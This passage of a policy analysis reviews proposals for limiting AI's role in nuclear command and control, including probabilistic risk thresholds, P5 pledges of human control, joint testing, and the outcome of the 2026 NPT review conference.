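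They took their alternative from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once mostly required specific safety features. In the 1970s they began to estimate the probability of whole chains of failures, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Such a rule specifies the required result but not the method. The regulator illustrates this with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

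For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggested keeping the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, one in ten million per year. To estimate this risk, analysts would draw an "event tree" that starts with a failure, such as a model hallucinating an attack, and multiply the chances that each safeguard then fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reports a false attack once every ten years. Backup systems miss one such report in a hundred, operators miss one in a hundred of those that remain, and leaders order a strike on one in ten of the reports that reach them. The annual risk is

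0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million, which is ten times the limit. The government would have to add a safeguard or remove the model. But the calculation treats the safeguards as independent. If the operators are looking at the same processed data as the backup system, they might miss half of the false reports that get past it. The risk would then be one in 20,000 per year, or 500 times the limit.

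The method is useful for exposing assumptions like this one, but much less convincing as a way to prove that a system is safe. Reactor engineers have failure records for pumps and valves from hundreds of plants, but nobody has a record of how often leaders order a strike on a false warning. Even without an accident, it would take about 30 million years of operation to be 95 per cent sure that the risk was below one in ten million a year. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques handle human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find they can't calculate the risk with confidence.

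They think the effort would be worthwhile even then, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That conclusion follows if the analysts find a risk that is clearly too high. If the analysts find only that they can't estimate the risk, they have learned more about the limits of the method than about whether the promises are adequate.

Saltini and Pan also object that other states would find prescriptive rules extremely difficult to check, and a numerical limit would be harder to verify than a ban. An inspector checking a ban on language models has to establish whether a system contains one, while checking a one-in-ten-million limit would require the design of the whole command system and a probability for every failure in it. The limit makes more sense as a standard that a government applies to itself. A proposal on the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop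 a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* page similarly suggests that the United States build a framework for its own NC3.

### What the February 2025 brief kept

The European Leadership Network published Saltini's brief two months after her article with Pan. She kept the 2023 rating's basic idea that the risk depends on the model, its role and the degree of human control. She dropped the five technological headings, the four levels of impact and the three levels of autonomy.

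The brief makes three useful additions. It considers redundancy, meaning backup systems that keep working when the AI fails. It covers systems next to NC3 as well as those inside it, which partly addresses Shanahan's concern. It also sets a "critical threshold", which is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences.

The brief deals with the image classifier better than the 2023 report did. In it, Saltini writes that an opaque vision model would be very risky in intelligence or early warning if it had no verification or backup, or was vulnerable to cyberattack and false outputs. If engineers could largely fix those weaknesses and the model only supplemented other systems, it could be beneficial. With this approach, the two raters could consider what would happen if the classifier were wrong, instead of arguing about whether it "analyses" or "identifies".

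The critical threshold is impossible to meet if taken literally, since no safeguard reduces a risk to zero. It is also hard to reconcile with the article, which accepted a small annual risk. A workable interpretation would be that no single AI failure should cause a disaster unless several other safeguards also fail. An image classifier could meet that standard if officers also had radar data and human analysts, but a language model that drafted the only list of options a leader saw probably would not.

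The brief does not mention the moratorium. Saltini instead calls for research to identify high-risk uses and set thresholds, which could later form the basis of an agreement among the nuclear-weapon states. The omission alone is weak evidence that she had changed her mind, because she addressed the brief's recommendations to the European Union, which has no nuclear weapons. Together with the article, though, it suggests that she had come to prefer limits on risk to a ban on particular models.

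### Whether any state has adopted a halt

None of the five governments has publicly agreed to the moratorium. Saltini had hoped they would discuss it at several meetings, including a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024. The summit's non-binding outcome document called for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France supported the document, but China did not. Saltini had also wanted the five to lay the groundwork for the 2026 NPT review conference. That conference ended without an agreed outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

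The UN General Assembly did not call for a halt either in its December 2025 resolution, which none of the five states supported. It demanded human control over nuclear command systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", and so assumed that some of these systems would use AI.

The closest recent proposal came from outside government in July 2026, when an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others in Rome issued a declaration calling for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Governments could consider their own integration careful rather than reckless, so even this treaty might allow much of what Saltini wanted to stop. The European Leadership Network commentary on the declaration says the treaty idea deserves serious consideration, but that smaller measures, such as crisis hotlines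 and regular safety reviews, are more promising in the near term.

Arms control groups now write as if AI integration has begun. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) says it is under way without the safety frameworks to manage it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command and control. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) is more measured, treating how to integrate AI as an increasingly relevant question for the United States as it modernises its NC3.

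These organisations campaign to reduce nuclear danger and have no more access to secret systems than Saltini had, so their descriptions don't establish which models any state has installed. A government could also be keeping language models out of its NC3 without announcing it. That would reduce the risk of an accident but do little to reassure a rival, and a later government could reverse the decision without outsiders noticing.

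## Other proposals for common ground and what became of them

The study's other proposals mostly ask the five nuclear-weapon states to promise, publish or talk, which should be easier than giving something up, as the moratorium would have required. By December 2026, there was little public sign that the five had taken up any of these proposals together. The nearest thing to a success was Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement on human control, but there is no public evidence that the study influenced it.

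The proposals come from Saltini's main report and from the reviews of Russian and British thinking.

| Proposal | Source |
| --- | --- |
| Five-state pledge of human control | Main report, British review |
| No interference with AI in nuclear systems | Russian review |
| Glossary of AI terms | Russian review |
| "Fear-mapping" | Main report, Russian review |
| Study of how auxiliary systems affect critical ones | Russian review |
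| AI risk plans in NPT national reports | Main report |
| Joint laboratory for attacking and testing AI systems | Main report |
| Regular talks among the five | Main report, Russian review |
| US-China and US-Russia talks, official and unofficial | Main report |

### Commitments

The simplest of these proposals is a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons. Saltini suggested building it on a January 2022 statement in which the five governments called avoiding war with each other and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". If Russian leaders believed that no American computer program could order a strike, they would have one less reason to fear a sudden launch and prepare to fire first.

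Saltini meant the pledge of human control to cover only the systems that remained after the moratorium had kept the riskiest models out of NC3. Without a moratorium, the pledge would also have to cover a language model that proposes options in a crisis, and it is badly suited to that. In the British review, she also asked the five states to move past general principles and write practical guidelines for AI in NC3, which would help more with this problem.

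Oleg Shakirov's proposal of non-interference is modelled on American and Soviet arms-control agreements, which barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means", chiefly the satellites it used to check compliance. According to the European Leadership Network's summary of the Russian review, experts have considered extending this rule to cover cyberattacks, non-military space assets and more countries. Shakirov wants states to discuss whether the rule could also protect AI in nuclear systems.

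Most of the benefit would come from fewer ambiguous intrusions. If technicians found foreign code in the software that sorts their country's radar signals, they might not know whether a spy put it there to copy data or an enemy was planning to blind the radar on the day of an attack. In a quiet year they would investigate, but in a crisis their leaders might assume the worst. If rivals had agreed to stay out of such systems and mostly kept their word, these discoveries would be rarer. Any that remained would look more sinister, though, because the intruder would have broken a promise to get in.

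Enforcement would be harder than it was for satellites. A government will usually notice an attack that blinds its satellite, but it may never notice tampering with its training data. It would also have to tell its rivals which networks to avoid, which would give them a list of targets. The five states could protect functions such as early warning instead of naming networks, but they would then argue about networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

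### Shared understanding

The five states already have a joint glossary of key nuclear terms, and Shakirov suggests adding a section on AI. A shared vocabulary would make one government less likely to mistake another's statement for a promise. Su and Yuan report some Chinese interest in agreeing with the other four on what would make a command system with AI "responsible, reliable and transparent", so the proposal might appeal to China.

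Definitions can be as contentious as rules, however. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Bruun and colleagues report, India, Japan and Singapore wanted the term to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Britain and most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the talks too much. The definition matters because it decides which weapons a future rule would cover. A nuclear glossary would have lower stakes because no rule is attached to it. But governments would still expect later negotiators to reuse it, so a state that wanted AI to draft options for its leaders would have a reason to define "decision support" broadly.

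Fear-mapping appears in both the main report and the Russian review. States would list their worst fears about AI in nuclear systems, analyze each one and work out how to avoid the outcome. Saltini proposed that the UN's disarmament office or its disarmament research institute collect the results. Some fears would probably rest on a misunderstanding. If Chinese officials feared that an American program could launch missiles by itself, American officials could describe the steps that people have to perform. But writing down a fear that American software will find China's mobile launchers would not remove it, because American commanders do want to find them.

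The five may already have stalled partway through this exercise. In the British chapter of *European and P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Dall'Arche, Doyle and colleagues, 2026), a collection of ELN commentaries, Sahil Shah writes that their talks on risk have mostly stayed at the level of identifying what drives it and how each state perceives it. He thinks they are unlikely to agree on these points because they see the threats so differently. He suggests that each state present its understanding of another's doctrine and weapons, and that the other then explain where this is right or wrong. That would suit fear-mapping well because each state would have to respond to the other's account.

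Shakirov's proposal to study auxiliary systems may be the most practical, though it seems too modest to attract attention. A government could do such a study by itself, without telling anyone what it found. According to the main report, people scarcely debate the effects of AI in these supporting systems. Suppose a program that schedules maintenance wrongly predicts faults in a third of a country's mobile launchers and recalls them to base in the same week. The program has no connection with warning or launch orders, but the commander now has fewer missiles that would survive an attack, and a rival sees unexplained movement in its satellite images.

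Shakirov also wants states to borrow risk assessment methods from other fields, as Saltini and Pan later did with nuclear reactors, and to look for uses of AI that would make relations more stable. States might be more receptive to the second idea than to most proposals, because several of the nuclear powers complained that the UN's 2025 resolution neglected the benefits of AI.

### Openness and joint testing

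Members of the NPT can submit national reports on how they carry out the treaty. Saltini wanted the nuclear-weapon states to include in these reports their plans for managing the risks of AI, particularly in nuclear decisions. Without revealing any software, a useful plan could set out who approves a new model, what tests the model has to pass and whether the warning system can work without it. Other governments could then compare successive reports and ask why a safeguard had disappeared.

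They could not check whether the plan was true, and a cautious ministry could just repeat principles it had already published. Many governments also seem to have little to say yet. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 member states replied when the UN secretary-general asked for views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. A similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024 had drawn replies from 73.

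Saltini proposed common methods for "red-teaming", in which testers play the attacker and try to make a system fail, and a central laboratory where countries would test their AI applications together. The laboratory is the most ambitious of these proposals and the least realistic. A Russian tester who found a way to make an American warning model fail would have learned how to make the American warning system fail. The Americans could fix that flaw, but they would have to wonder whether the tester had found others and not reported them.

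The five states could still use common testing methods without the laboratory. They could agree on a set of tests, try them on a publicly available model that none of them uses, and then each run the tests privately on its own systems. No state would learn how a rival's software had scored, but a government that had never thought of testing its classifier on jammed or faked signals might start to do so.

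### Talks between governments and between experts

Saltini thought US relations with China and Russia mattered most. She proposed track 1 talks, between officials, on keeping human control and on the danger of relying too much on automation. Track 2 talks, between unofficial experts, would cover how to make human oversight work in practice and test whether a system is reliable. She also wanted technology companies to inform the expert talks. The division makes sense because officials can commit their governments but have to stick to instructions, while experts can discuss an awkward idea without anyone mistaking it for policy.

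The Biden-Xi statement came a year after the report and closely matches the subject proposed there for official talks. But the United States had already joined Britain and France in promising human control in 2022, so it had its own reasons to want China to do the same. The statement also covered only one principle, and regular talks do not seem to have followed.

Thomas Countryman, a former American arms-control official, writes in his chapter for Dall'Arche and colleagues that a senior State Department official was asked at a congressional hearing in March 2026 whether Washington had sought direct talks with Russia or China. The official could only reply that Washington planned to work through the five-state talks. Countryman adds that China also treats those talks as a substitute for direct discussions with the United States. Tianjiao Jiang, who wrote the chapter on China, urged the two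 countries in April to resume their dialogue on strategic stability, so it had evidently lapsed.

The five-state talks were in no condition to take on this work. Countryman calls the recent meetings infrequent, lower-level and less substantive than before. Britain chaired the talks in the months before the 2026 NPT Review Conference. Shah noted "the absence of structured P5 engagement" on how AI was changing relations between nuclear powers. He proposed that delegations include technologists and that the five perhaps set up a working group on AI, with common minimum standards for human control. In 2023, Shakirov had similarly proposed regular exchanges that included people who work with AI.

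The group keeps most of its work confidential, so officials may have discussed AI informally. Emmanuelle Maitre, writing on France in the same collection, reports that some members had indicated they could adopt no new measures in this setting under current circumstances, which is a reason to doubt that they agreed on anything.

Unofficial talks have fared better. Shah describes considerable track 2 work among experts from the five countries, but warns governments not to assume that its findings reach the officials who need them. He wants the organizers of these dialogues to brief the five governments directly.

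### Rand's warning and the 2026 review conference

Rand (2024), a researcher at Stanford, argued in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* that official talks could also harm cooperation on other subjects. The paper followed a preparatory meeting for the review conference, where delegates had called for more attention to AI. Many hoped that a shared interest in avoiding accidents would instead revive that cooperation.

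Rand worried most that governments would tie AI to their existing disputes. A state might refuse to discuss AI in its nuclear command unless its rival first cut the missiles that made fast decisions necessary. Both problems would then be harder to solve. Russia had already refused arms-control talks with the United States, saying it could not separate them from the war in Ukraine. Rand also feared that vague discussions would exaggerate what AI can do and so encourage an arms race, and that diplomats without technical knowledge would discuss AI in private.

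She still wanted the subject discussed, and proposed a separate forum with technical experts. It would start with something narrow, such as using AI to analyse satellite images when checking compliance with a treaty, because she thought AI in nuclear command was too contentious and ill-defined to be the first topic. The forum's findings could later feed into the NPT meetings and the five-state talks.

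The review conference in New York tested part of this. It ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks, the third review conference in a row to end without agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet, said that delegates had difficulties with more than one section of the final draft. A major one was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text and Iran refused to accept it. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, also blames a deadlock over Iran.

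Elbahtimy recounts in *One Day To Go* that the second revision of the draft had called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons and for measures to reduce the risks of AI. The third revision replaced this with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies. Even if delegates had adopted that wording, it would have been little progress, because the draft from the previous conference already had a paragraph about dialogue on such technologies, which Saltini had cited.

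InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. If so, the other four states were at least willing to leave a sentence on human control in a draft, five months after three of them voted against a UN resolution on the subject. The sentence was less demanding than the resolution, which may explain the difference. But a delegation can let a draft pass without comment and still not endorse it, and Elbahtimy's account confirms only that the wording was dropped.

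Rand was right that the discussion would be unproductive. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) also concludes that the conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. Her fear that AI would damage consensus looks less justified, because the passage on human control was removed before the talks collapsed over other issues. If Russia was determined to remove the passage, keeping it might have caused trouble.

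Rand's alternative, however, faces many of the same obstacles. She modeled it on the expert group on autonomous weapons, which she acknowledged had failed to agree on definitions. The UN General Assembly has since arranged three days of informal exchanges on military AI, planned for Geneva in June 2026 and open to scientists and companies. This is closer to what she wanted, but the United States and Russia voted against the resolution. A new forum can keep discussion of AI separate from the dispute over Iran, but the same governments still have to take part.

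Biden and Xi also agreed on human control three months after her article, though she had thought that subject too difficult to start with. They did so in private talks between their two governments, which fits her doubts about large conferences. But the agreement suggests that she was wrong to postpone the subject, at least when leaders want only a short statement of principle.

The next review conference is not due until 2031, according to Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). States can publish their AI risk plans before then, but they have lost their main opportunity to ask each other about them.

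### Summits, roundtables and Firebreaks

The summits on responsible military AI have kept human control on the agenda but have not produced a commitment to it from all five states. After the 2024 Seoul summit, the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. In the meantime, an independent commission created by the first summit published a guidance report for governments, which South Korea launched at a UN Security Council debate. The summits cover every military use of AI, so they are a better place to repeat a principle about nuclear weapons than to work out how a warning centre should apply it.

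A series of unofficial meetings in Geneva came closer to that kind of detail. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) describes four roundtables that the group ran with the Geneva Centre for Security Policy between 2022 and 2024. The series began before the ELN published its study, so the study did not prompt it. Political leaders, military officials, strategists and AI specialists from the five countries attended the last meeting, in December 2024.

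The participants discussed how to implement the new Biden-Xi agreement, the kind of work Saltini had wanted track 2 to do. Their principle of human control went further than the agreement because it included human assessment of the output of AI decision-support systems. They wanted operators to have another source to compare with when a probabilistic system detects a threat. Players in the ELN's exercises had asked for the same thing. The participants also wanted AI decisions to be explainable to operators and to comply with the laws of war.

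They were less hopeful about transparency, which they called ideal but hard to achieve, because it would mean little without verification, and verification did not look practical in the short term. This weakens the case for the national reports, though it matters less for a plan that a government publishes mainly to discipline itself. The organisers had consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, so the ideas had a route to officials, but no government has publicly adopted the principles as a set.

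The ELN's own work has reached officials in a few documented cases. Saltini's 2025 brief prompted the question in the House of Lords, and the ELN republished it with permission from the European Union's diplomatic service. Neither case shows that a government changed its policy.

The European Leadership Network has since joined a project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York and described on the network's *Firebreaks* page. The project starts from the weakness of the human-control pledge, as the partners consider keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient to prevent all conceivable categories of accidents" that AI could cause. They also call earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". That is a fair criticism of the 2023 list, since most of its proposals came without a draft text or anyone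 to carry them out.

The partners plan to draft specific policy options and test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States. The ELN will contribute to the next step, asking experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same measures would work there. Starting with the United States is practical because it publishes the most about its nuclear command, but the resulting measures may depend on American conditions. For example, a review that Congress orders and partly publishes would be hard to copy in France, and harder still in Russia or China.
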